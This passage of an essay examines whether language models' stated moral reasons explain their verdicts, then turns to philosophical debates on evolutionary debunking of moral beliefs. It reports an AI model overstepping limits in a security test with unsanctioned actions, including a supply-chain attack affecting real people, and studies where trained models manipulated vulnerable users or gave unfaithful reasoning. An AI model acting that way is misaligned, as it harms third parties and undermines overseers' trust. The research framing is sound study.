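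The rewards are the least realistic part of both studies, because no developer would deliberately reward only violations of the constitution it plans to use. But milder conflicts are common. For example, a constitution may call for honesty while judges reward the sycophancy described earlier.

Howe and Carroll ask what would happen if only 5% of the training data rewarded the wrong behaviour. The answer probably depends on whether the model can tell which 5%. If 5% of raters prefer the forbidden answer and rate the same questions as everyone else, the scoring formula from earlier gives the permitted answer a lead of about 2.9 points, so reinforcement makes the forbidden answer rarer. If the wrong rewards all go to one recognisable kind of question, the model can learn to give the forbidden answer there and behave well everywhere else. Williams and Carroll's models did something like this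 when they manipulated the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable to it. Questions from worried parents about diaries would also be easy to recognise.

Rewarding good behavior as well may not be enough to prevent this. In one version of their experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for following the constitution on other questions while continuing to reward harmful answers to requests in the special form. Harmful answers increased more slowly but still reached 65%.

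Howe and Carroll chose tasks that a model can answer without written reasoning, and they wonder whether motivated reasoning would be rarer on tasks that require it. In a long calculation, a step distorted by motivated reasoning tends to produce a wrong result. A model can answer most moral questions, such as the yes-or-no question about the diary, without writing out any reasoning, so this possible safeguard would mostly not apply to them.

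In these experiments, a constitution had already stated which answer was wrong. When a model defends reading the diary, there is no such rule to show whether it weighed the case or merely argued for the verdict that training had favoured. The comparison between caution and risk suggests a test. Researchers could reward one copy of a model for siding with parents and another for siding with teenagers, then give both the same cases, some with strong evidence of danger and some with none. If each copy kept its verdict and changed only its arguments, it would be arguing for whatever it had been rewarded for. If strong enough evidence brought both copies to the same verdict, their reasoning would still be responding to the case.

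## Do a model's stated moral reasons explain its verdicts?

A model's stated reasons sometimes leave out what changed its answer. It is hard to say how often this happens on moral questions, because most research examines the verdicts or the wording of the reasons, but rarely the connection between them. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models. All but one assessed verdicts, and only 33 asked the models for justifications.

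### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose a model tells a parent that reading their teenager's diary was fine because the teenager might have been in danger. A researcher can test this explanation by changing one detail and asking again. If the model approves when the parent says "I feel awful about it" and disapproves when that sentence is removed, but its stated reasons mention only danger, those reasons leave out something that affected the verdict. The researcher can also remove the danger. If the model still approves, danger probably didn't decide the verdict.

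Passing such a test proves less than failing it, because a model may mention the parent's guilt even if the guilt did not influence the verdict. A model's written reasons can have produced its verdict only if they came first. Researchers can check whether earlier reasons had an effect by editing them to see whether the verdict changes.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can misrepresent what caused a model's answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 in models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment with hinted answers, described earlier, is a more recent example.

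Models' moral verdicts also respond to things that shouldn't matter. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a finding by Shaw and colleagues that incidental emotional details can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model affected in this way can't fully explain its verdict without citing a bad reason.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed details that plausibly do matter. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader because nothing else will save the hostages. Then they made small changes to each dilemma. Some versions spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some turned strangers into family. Since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next,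 the researchers asked about each version 60 times, using several wordings and both orders of the options. They then calculated

shift = P(break the rule, changed version) − P(break the rule, original version).

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average they responded most to the spelled-out consequences, whereas the 132 people surveyed responded more to family ties and vivid suffering. In one small Llama model, the researchers could strengthen or cancel the shift by adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the changed dilemmas from the originals.

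The facts of a case therefore influence verdicts. But Sauter and Schirmer measured choices, not explanations, and a shift of this size would make explanations hard to assess. Suppose that making the hostages family members leads a model to choose killing in 30% of its answers instead of 20%. If the change never makes the model less willing to kill, two-thirds of the answers in favour of killing would have occurred anyway. An explanation that doesn't mention the family could be accurate for those answers and incomplete for the rest, and nobody can tell which are which. Faithfulness is easiest to test when a change almost always reverses the verdict.

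### The language of high principle

Kasat and colleagues studied the reasons themselves. They used a theory by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle think about social expectations and rules, and those at the top appeal to abstract principles. The stages classify a person's reasons, and people can reach the same verdict at any of them, as the diary example shows:

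| Stage | A reason not to read the diary | Models' answers | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You will be in trouble if your child finds out. | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Your child will stop doing you favours. | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Good parents don't snoop. | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | The family has a rule about private belongings. | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | People have a right to privacy that others should respect. | 55% | 15% |
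| 6 | Every person deserves respect, whatever their age. | 31% | 5% |

The percentages come from Kasat and colleagues, who gave 13 models six dilemmas. One was Kohlberg's story about Heinz, who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug. Others involved a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat and a broken promise. The researchers asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step first, or to answer as a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses. Another language model then assigned each response to a stage. Three judging models gave similar average scores.

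The judges placed 86% of the responses at the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Asking a model to play a philosopher made no significant difference.

The comparison with people is rough because Kasat and colleagues took the human percentages from earlier research, including the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. They did not collect human answers to the six dilemmas for the same judges to score. People might also mention rights and dignity more often when writing a careful answer for a stranger than in conversation.

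The scoring also depends heavily on language, and answers with denser meaning and more complex syntax tended to receive higher stages. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their judges had also gone through preference training and might simply recognise a familiar style. The study therefore shows that models usually write in the language of principle, but we cannot tell from a high score whether a principle was well chosen or correctly applied.

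Kasat and colleagues also report "moral decoupling", in which a model gives high-stage reasons for a choice that fits a lower stage. Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall. The gap between them was widest in three mid-sized models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and narrowest in the largest models trained for reasoning.

A mismatch of this kind could show that the reasons did not produce the choice. If a model praises the teenager's right to privacy and then recommends reading the diary with no further argument, its stated reason does not support its recommendation. But the researchers do not explain how they assigned a stage to a choice. This is difficult because, as the table shows, leaving the diary alone fits all six stages. Without a clear rule for matching choices to stages, some of the apparent mismatches could come from the scoring.

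Each model's stage varied little between dilemmas, and they also argue that a system that gives identical outputs to different problems is not reasoning about the problems. But two answers at the same stage can be very different. An argument about a patient's right to the truth and one about a starving person's right to food might both belong at stage 5. The statistic they use mainly measures whether the models that score higher on one dilemma also score higher on the others, so it can't show that a model ignored the details of a case. Sauter and Schirmer's results suggest that models do respond to such details, at least in their choices.

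### Can models identify what matters?

We might expect a model that merely imitated moral language to miss many of the considerations a philosopher would raise. Zhu and Lazar tested this with MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics (lists of points a good analysis should cover). In the original MoReBench study, even strong models covered only about 60 to 75% of the rubrics in their free-form answers.

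Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair. The philosophers had been listing everything relevant, while the models had been writing an analysis, which normally leaves some points out. They therefore asked the models to write rubrics as well, and used the benchmark's own judging model to check which of the philosophers' points appeared in them:

| Model | Coverage in its rubric | Coverage in its free-form answer |
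|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |

The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had raised and 2,542 that only the philosophers had, even though they had chosen dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. However, much of the models' lead came from points about practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting both sides or suggesting practical steps. The totals were much closer on consequences, duties and rights, and role obligations, with 1,448 points for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the other points may not count as substantive moral considerations.

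They also argue that some of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. For example, a criterion might require an answer both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 criteria as breaking the benchmark's own requirement of generality and proposed new versions, which a Gemini model reviewed. With the rewritten criteria, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

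This shows that the original scores depended partly on the wording of the criteria, but the new criteria may be too easy. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0% on them, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2%. A high score is also weaker evidence about a model's reasoning if the criteria no longer require the model to explain how a consideration affects its conclusion.

Other evidence suggests that models find relevant considerations more easily when someone has already removed the irrelevant details from a case. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had 590 people compare answers from six models with answers from non-philosophers, using what the researchers judged to be the best of several human answers to each case. On standard short dilemmas, every model did at least as well as the human answers on all five aspects of moral reasoning. GPT-4o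 had the largest lead in identifying morally relevant features, with a score implying that raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

The raters may have responded partly to style, as raters may have in the studies of moral advice described earlier. When Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts. A model might therefore analyse a dilemma very well when it is labelled "privacy versus safety" but overlook the same conflict in a long message about a difficult week at home.

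Zhu and Lazar's results make it hard to dismiss models' moral reasoning as empty phrases, because a model that can list most of a philosopher's considerations has moral knowledge in at least a practical sense. But Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether the model uses that knowledge to reach a verdict.

### Did preference training teach models to sound principled?

Kasat and colleagues propose that alignment training taught models the language of mature moral judgment without the reasoning it normally expresses. They call this "moral ventriloquism". The idea is plausible, because judges who compare answers might well favour those that mention dignity and rights, but the experiment barely tests it.

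The researchers sorted the 13 models into three groups: general-purpose models trained with RLHF, models tuned for coding, and models tuned for reasoning. None was purely pretrained, so the comparison could show whether different kinds of later training had different effects, but not whether models already sounded this way before preference training.

Even the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. If the type of training made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065), and the usual cutoff is 5%. This does not prove that training has no effect, particularly with so few models. The analysis also treated 234 scores as independent observations, although each model had supplied 18 of them. Scores from the same model tend to be similar, so treating them as independent usually makes the evidence look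 stronger than it is.

Kasat and colleagues note that a model tuned for coding used less moral vocabulary than the general-purpose models. This fits their proposal, but a different model, Qwen3-32B, had the lowest average stage. They acknowledge that their argument may be partly circular, because the descriptions of Kohlberg's top stages resemble what alignment training is meant to encourage. They describe the link to training as a correlation, not a proven cause.

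Pretraining could be the source instead. The text that models learn to predict includes philosophy, court judgments and advice columns, which often appeal to principles. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) looked for moral competence in four pretrained models that had received no preference training or any other further training.

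Because a pretrained model may not answer a direct question, Alizadeh and colleagues used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which works on a large set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Label a few of the claims true or false at random.
2. Propose a label for another claim, or a new label for an earlier one.
3. Use the pretrained model to calculate how well each label can be predicted from all the others, and subtract a penalty for contradictions.
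4. Keep the proposed label if the total score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search does not get stuck.
5. Repeat.

The procedure receives no human input about which claims are true, but its labels agreed with crowdworkers' moral judgments at least 81% of the time in all four models. Chatbot versions of the same models agreed less often when asked directly. On everyday moral questions from ETHICS, the method raised Mistral 7B's agreement with the accepted answers from 67% to 96%. On questions that required comparing the total welfare in two situations, it raised the same model's agreement only from 49% to 60%.

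A model therefore has much of the information needed to predict ordinary moral verdicts before any judge has rewarded it. But when the researchers asked their questions directly, the pretrained models did worse than the chatbot versions, and the smallest Llama model did little better than chance. Later training may mainly make existing moral knowledge easier to use, but the results don't rule out that it also adds some.

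The benchmark might have given the pretrained models an unfair advantage. Huang, Kwak and An warn in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) that ETHICS is older than the models they tested and may be in those models' training data. Agreement with crowdworkers shows only that a model can predict popular verdicts. The method produces only labels, so it can't show what reasons a pretrained model would give or what stage Kasat's judges would assign to them.

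Even if a model had moral knowledge before preference training, that training may still have distorted its verdicts. In the comparison of Llama versions described earlier, only the chatbot version showed a strong bias towards inaction. A model could learn from pretraining that neglecting someone in need is wrong, then learn from later training to recommend inaction anyway.

### Do the reasons make a difference to the verdict?

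*Agreement Is Not Alignment*, which found that people and models often reach the same verdict for different reasons, also measured how far those reasons overlapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict of the human annotators on 88 to 89% of 500 items. For everyday wrongs, the annotators and models also chose from a list of ten moral principles. The study measured the overlap between two choices as

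number of principles both chose / number of principles either chose.

If one annotator chooses harm and honesty and another chooses honesty and respect, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is one-third. The average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between the three leading models. So people disagreed with the models only slightly more than with one another, while the models agreed with one another much more than people did. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

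In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, whereas every model called it morally wrong. Changing "stole" to "borrowed" would help test the models' explanation, because the excuse would be just as irrelevant but would no longer involve theft. A model that had rejected the original excuse only because of the theft might accept the new one. If a model still rejected the excuse, its original explanation would have left out at least part of what it was responding to. The study did not include this kind of test, and it does not treat the stated reasons as causes of the verdicts.

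Huang and colleagues come closer to a causal test, because they changed how models reasoned. They asked six OpenAI models about 100 moral scenarios. In one condition, the models reasoned in four steps and could draw on any ethical theory. In another, they had to follow a single theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall benefits, or Kantian ethics, which judges them by duties. The models agreed with the benchmarks' answers 60.8% of the time when they could mix theories and 53.4% when they had to follow one. Without the four steps, agreement was about 54% whether or not they could mix theories.

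Instructions about how to reason therefore changed some verdicts. We would expect this if the written reasoning contributed to the verdict, but an instruction to think like a utilitarian could also influence the verdict directly. The single-theory figure averages over five theories, some of which may disagree with the benchmark's answers.

The researchers then examined the reasoning of three models in more detail. A scoring model divided 100 points among the five theories at every step, and the leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time. A small change in emphasis could produce a new leader, because the theory that led most often at each step typically received only 24 to 28 points on average, when an even split would give each theory 20. Huang and colleagues also calculate a score called "faithfulness", but it rates whether the changes of theory are justified,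 not whether the reasoning reports what caused the verdict. The scoring model rated the justification for these changes low, while human annotators endorsed 94.4% of the changes they were asked about.

A smaller experiment suggests that a model's verdicts may depend only weakly on its stated reasons. Huang and colleagues took 40 pieces of reasoning from two open models and tried to persuade the models to change their verdicts. Appeals to authority produced a full or partial change in at least 95% of cases. An expert's disagreement can be a good reason to reconsider, but it doesn't refute the original argument. If the verdicts had been based on the stated reasons, one would expect fewer of them to change.

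### Does a model act on the reasons it can give?

Even if sound reasons determine a model's verdicts, they may not guide its behaviour. As Snoswell and colleagues point out, a model's ability to understand moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on that understanding. Of the 69 evaluations in their survey, 66 used fixed test cases and only two used interactive scenarios, so few could have detected a model failing to act on what it understands.

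In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests are deliberately permissive, with internet access allowed and some safety filters switched off, to find out what a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In October, AISI published a further study of why the model had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on.

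The number of such runs does not show whether the model recognised the harm, because its task was to provide data, not to make a moral judgment. Several of the models Kilov and colleagues tested missed morally relevant facts when nobody pointed them out. Mythos 5 may have done the same, or it may have recognised the harm and continued anyway.

A model that condemns such an attack when asked about it directly has the relevant moral knowledge, but that knowledge may have no effect while the model is working on another task.

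Suppose a parent asks a model whether to read their teenager's diary, and it gives a thoughtful answer about trust and the teenager's right to privacy. The answer is good evidence that the model can recognise these considerations, which it may well have learned before preference training. It is much weaker evidence that these considerations determined its verdict. Nobody has yet shown whether preference training is why the answer sounds so principled.

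## Why do some philosophers think reasoning protects moral beliefs from debunking?

Some philosophers think that a moral belief reached by reasoning can be justified even if evolution explains people's moral instincts. This is the reason-based reply to debunking arguments. Natural selection presumably favoured a general capacity to reason because it helped people solve more pressing problems, but people later used it for mathematics and physics that never helped their ancestors survive, such as quantum theory. These philosophers think that it also lets people discover moral truths.

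### How could evolution produce a grasp of moral truth?

*The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) gives a widely discussed version of the reply. It starts from a problem that the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not solve. Sidgwick found two principles equally reasonable. The first, universal benevolence, is that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. The second, rational egoism, is that each person has reason to pursue only their own good. The two conflict whenever someone could do more good for strangers by sacrificing some of their own good.

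De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to choose between them. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) sets out their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The ability to reason helped people survive by solving problems that threatened them.
2. This ability "comes as a package". Evolution could not easily have kept the useful parts without also allowing advanced mathematics and a grasp of moral truths.
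3. Believing in universal benevolence does not help anyone survive or reproduce, and probably makes it harder.
4. Natural selection therefore did not favour that belief directly, and the best explanation of why people hold it is that they reached it by reasoning.
5. Natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, so the intuitive appeal of egoism is not evidence for it.

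De Lazari-Radek and Singer trust a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and if it can't plausibly be explained as the product of evolution or another process that doesn't track truth. They think universal benevolence passes all three tests, and point to leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism who taught something like it. A parent's strong conviction that their own child matters more than a stranger's fails the third test.

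The 2015 article objects that evolution does explain the belief in benevolence, though only indirectly. If reasoning spread because it was useful, and the belief is a by-product of reasoning, we can explain the belief without assuming it is true. This explanation shows how people could have come to grasp moral truths, but not that they did.

The comparison with mathematics doesn't remove this difficulty. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and engineers who relied on bad arithmetic would soon find out. So we have independent grounds to think the package includes mathematics, but no comparable test for whether it includes ethics.

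Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, describes several other philosophers who defend the reply without relying on a single principle. Derek Parfit held that evolution partly produced our ability to make moral judgments but later stopped governing it. William FitzPatrick points out that people can train their evolved capacities in good methods, as they do when they learn differential geometry, and argues that they could do the same in ethics. Scarfone finds this kind of response powerful but short on detail, because it offers no principled way to tell which moral judgments are justified. A physics student's training includes experiments that expose mistakes, and defenders of the reply would need to say what exposes mistakes in ethics.

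### Kahane's dilemma

Universal benevolence requires people to weigh everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, a person needs other beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that this belief is one of the easiest to explain by evolution, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants.

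De Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to debunk partiality towards oneself and one's family, it also debunks the belief that suffering is bad, and benevolence no longer gives any guidance. If people can defend their belief about suffering despite its evolutionary origin, they can defend partiality in the same way.

Kahane considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to deny that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad, but the case against partiality depends on that explanation. A tendency to put your family first has little survival value unless you also believe that injury and death are bad for them, so evolution must have favoured the tendency and the belief together.

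One could also say that reasoning independently confirms that pain is bad, and that evolution happened to push people towards a true belief. But many people would say that reasoning also confirms that they may put their own children first. One could instead assume that pain is bad when assessing whether evolution led people to the truth about it. Kahane leaves open whether this begs the question, because a defender of partiality could argue the same way.

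One could also abandon realism, as Street does, and say that the badness of pain depends on people's attitudes. The evolutionary argument then threatens neither the belief that pain is bad nor partiality.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated part of this problem. They replied that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, these explanations don't favor any theory over the others or show that all of them are false. Kahane compares this situation to that of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that brainwashing produced all their opinions, they should conclude that they have no reason to think the leader is great, rather than resume the discussion.

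Some unusual theories of well-being might survive debunking, such as the view that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation, because evolution is unlikely to have favoured that belief. But Singer would surely reject a form of utilitarianism that promoted contemplation and ignored agony. Kahane thinks Singer could reject it only by appealing to the intuition that suffering is bad, a kind of appeal he has long criticised in others.

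The dilemma weakens the argument against partiality more than it weakens the reason-based reply. If careful reasoning supports both the badness of pain and some partiality, it can protect both beliefs. If it supports only the badness of pain, then, as Kahane observes, the reasoning has already refuted partiality and the appeal to evolution is unnecessary.

### Is egoism any easier to debunk than benevolence?

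Several philosophers also doubt that evolution explains egoism better than benevolence. Crisp (2016) argues that the two principles are equally vulnerable to debunking. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, agrees that debunking arguments defeat both principles or neither. Andes adds that, given de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own view of reason, such arguments are irrelevant to the choice between them.

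Crisp returned to the subject in 2025, in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. He argues that social life would have favoured people who cared about their relatives and were somewhat biased towards themselves. We would not expect evolution to produce a strict egoist, who sees no reason to help their own children except for personal benefit, or a strict utilitarian. An egoist can therefore also claim to have reached their principle by reasoning. They could add that arithmetic is useful for survival too, and that this is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

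Crisp also questions how much agreement there is on benevolence. The religious and ethical traditions that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite mostly base duties on roles or reciprocity rather than on impersonal concern for everyone. These traditions also tend to approve of some self-love, so an egoist could cite them too. Sidgwick thought it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others, but Crisp suspects that most people would disagree.

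Despite these criticisms, Crisp has moved closer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion. Crisp imagines one planet whose inhabitants give up something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give up their own good for others, without caring who benefits. The first group now seems to Crisp more open to being called irrational. Crisp has also become less sure that a self persists through a person's life, which egoism seems to require. These arguments concern value and personal identity, and rely little on evolution. If they are good, they illustrate the reason-based reply better than the argument from evolution does, because reflection changed a philosopher's mind.

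However, Crisp also thinks that philosophers should suspend judgment when equally capable people disagree with them. That is a problem for the test of independent agreement, because careful thinkers have long disagreed about egoism, benevolence and partiality.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

These philosophers mostly assume that at least some people reach moral beliefs by reasoning, but psychologists have questioned how often that happens. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention the dangers of inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer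 emotionally, although in the story they don't. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is.

According to Haidt, a quick intuition usually causes a moral judgment, and reasoning comes later, if someone asks for a justification. The person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. In an earlier study, Haidt and colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Whether people said that seeing the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than what they said about harm.

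Haidt accepts that reasoning sometimes matters. One person's reasons can change another person's mind, mostly by triggering new intuitions. People can also change their own minds, for example by imagining themselves in someone else's position. Pure argument can override an intuition too, but Haidt expects this to happen rarely, and mainly when the intuition is weak. Philosophers may be an exception, because they are one of the few groups that researchers have found to reason well.

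If Haidt is right that reasoning does not produce most moral judgments, the reliability of reasoning cannot protect those judgments from debunking. Andes notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Haidt's work on cases like Julie and Mark's but do not discuss what his general theory would mean for benevolence. Someone might feel sympathy for a suffering stranger first and find the principle of benevolence afterwards.

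But the evidence was limited. Much of it came from research on other kinds of judgment, and Haidt offered the theory as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. The story of Julie and Mark is also unusual because it was designed to remove the most common objections. People who still condemn the siblings but can't say why might be relying on a sensible rule against taking such risks, and one good outcome doesn't refute that rule.

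### Reasoning as a way to persuade others

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, offer an evolutionary explanation for the behaviour Haidt describes. People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners must be careful what they accept. A speaker they don't fully trust can still convince them by giving reasons. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate such arguments.

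If so, people should be good at finding support for their own side and poor at finding objections to it. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, people answered general-knowledge questions and then gave reasons for or against their answers. Asking for supporting reasons did not affect their confidence, presumably because they had already thought of some. Asking for opposing reasons made them much less overconfident.

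In another experiment, by Valdesolo and DeSteno, participants could give themselves a short, enjoyable task and leave a long, difficult one to somebody else. Those who did so rated their behaviour as fairer than the people left with the difficult task did. The difference disappeared when participants had to make the judgment while their minds were busy with something else, so they seem to have used reasoning to excuse their behaviour.

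De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reason-based reply assumes that reasoning was useful because it got things right. If it was useful because it won arguments, a debunker can agree that it is a general capacity and still doubt that it leads to moral truth. For example, a parent who wants to read a teenager's diary may think it over and only come up with better excuses for doing so.

### Do philosophers reason any better?

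Some philosophers respond that these studies tested the wrong people, because evidence that ordinary people's intuitions are unreliable does not show that trained philosophers' intuitions are too. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the "expertise defense".

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups familiar moral cases in different orders. These included the two trolley cases described earlier. Participants who read about pushing the man first were more likely to judge it morally equivalent to diverting the trolley. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

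The researchers then asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Someone who accepts it can condemn pushing the man while allowing the trolley to be diverted. The order in which philosophers had read the cases substantially influenced which principles they endorsed, as we would expect if they were choosing principles to fit the verdicts they had just given.

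The results were mixed, however. Order affected philosophers' endorsement of double effect and of a principle about moral luck (whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than one who gets home safely), but not of a principle that distinguishes harmful actions from omissions. Among non-philosophers, the pattern was reversed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe the evidence about principles as tentative.

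A larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested ways to remove the bias. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

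As well as trolley cases, the study included a choice about a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Both would save 200 people on average. Some participants read the same options in terms of deaths, with 600 people certain to die under the first programme. People usually prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

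Philosophers were at least as susceptible as the other academics to the order of the cases and the wording of the options. The extra time for reflection did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they knew these problems, had stable opinions about them or were experts on them.

Fifteen seconds is very different from the years a philosopher might spend defending a principle against critics, so the study cannot show that such work is useless. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention evidence that philosophers do unusually well on mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments better than comparison groups do. Philosophers may therefore argue well from their judgments about cases while irrelevant factors still affect those judgments.

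Part of this result could support de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who reject adjusting principles to fit common verdicts about cases and prefer to rely on intuitions about abstract principles. But in the 2012 experiments, the order of the cases also affected which abstract principles philosophers accepted.

### Can other people correct a biased reasoner?

Mercier and Sperber argue that people are much better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing their own, as long as they have no stake in the conclusion, and they do not conclude that reasoning is a poor guide to truth. Their evidence includes the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.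 Many choose E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

Only about 10% of people solve the problem alone, but groups that discussed it reached about 80%. If each of five people had an independent 10% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Mercier and Sperber report that groups often find the right answer even when no member had it at first, by rejecting the mistakes in each proposal and keeping what is correct. So copying a member who already knew the answer would not be enough to explain the groups' success. Transcripts also show that most members changed their minds only after someone convinced them they were wrong.

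The reason-based reply can be defended even if reasoning evolved for persuasion. Listeners who believed every argument would have been easy to exploit, and Mercier and Sperber argue that communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it too. If listeners learned to reject bad arguments, speakers needed better ones to persuade them. A capacity shaped for persuasion could therefore still respond to good reasons.

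The defence depends on who is listening, because people in a group that already agrees tend to give one another more reasons for the same opinion and become more confident of it. The selection task also has an answer that anyone can demonstrate. On questions without such an answer, Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to win, but they accept that the group may still not reach the truth.

Moral bias can also affect an entire audience. If everyone has evolved to favour their own children, a weak argument for doing so may go unchallenged. Listeners can also be lenient towards conclusions they like. The Finnish participants described earlier were lenient in this way when they rated fallacies that matched their opinions. Public argument works better when it includes people who don't share the bias, particularly those it harms. Mercier and Sperber credit such argument with moral achievements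 like the abolition of slavery.

### What would reasoning have to be like?

The reason-based reply can work without the claim that universal benevolence is true, and even if reasoning evolved for persuasion. But for reasoning to protect a moral belief, any reasoner would have to meet four conditions:

1. The process that produced the reasoner's capacity favoured good arguments over bad ones. Selection for persuasion can satisfy this condition if the audience can usually tell them apart.
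2. The capacity is reliable on moral questions, not just on questions where mistakes are easy to discover.
3. The belief depends on the reasoning. If the reasoner would have kept the same verdict after losing every argument for it, the quality of those arguments does not protect it.
4. The reasoning has some starting point that the debunking argument does not undermine. Even a perfect reasoner can reach false conclusions from false premises.

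The group experiments suggest that people meet the first condition fairly well when they argue with others. It is harder to show that they meet the second, because they would need some way to recognise moral mistakes. Haidt's work casts doubt on whether they meet the third for many everyday judgments, although people do sometimes reason their way out of a moral belief, as Crisp did.

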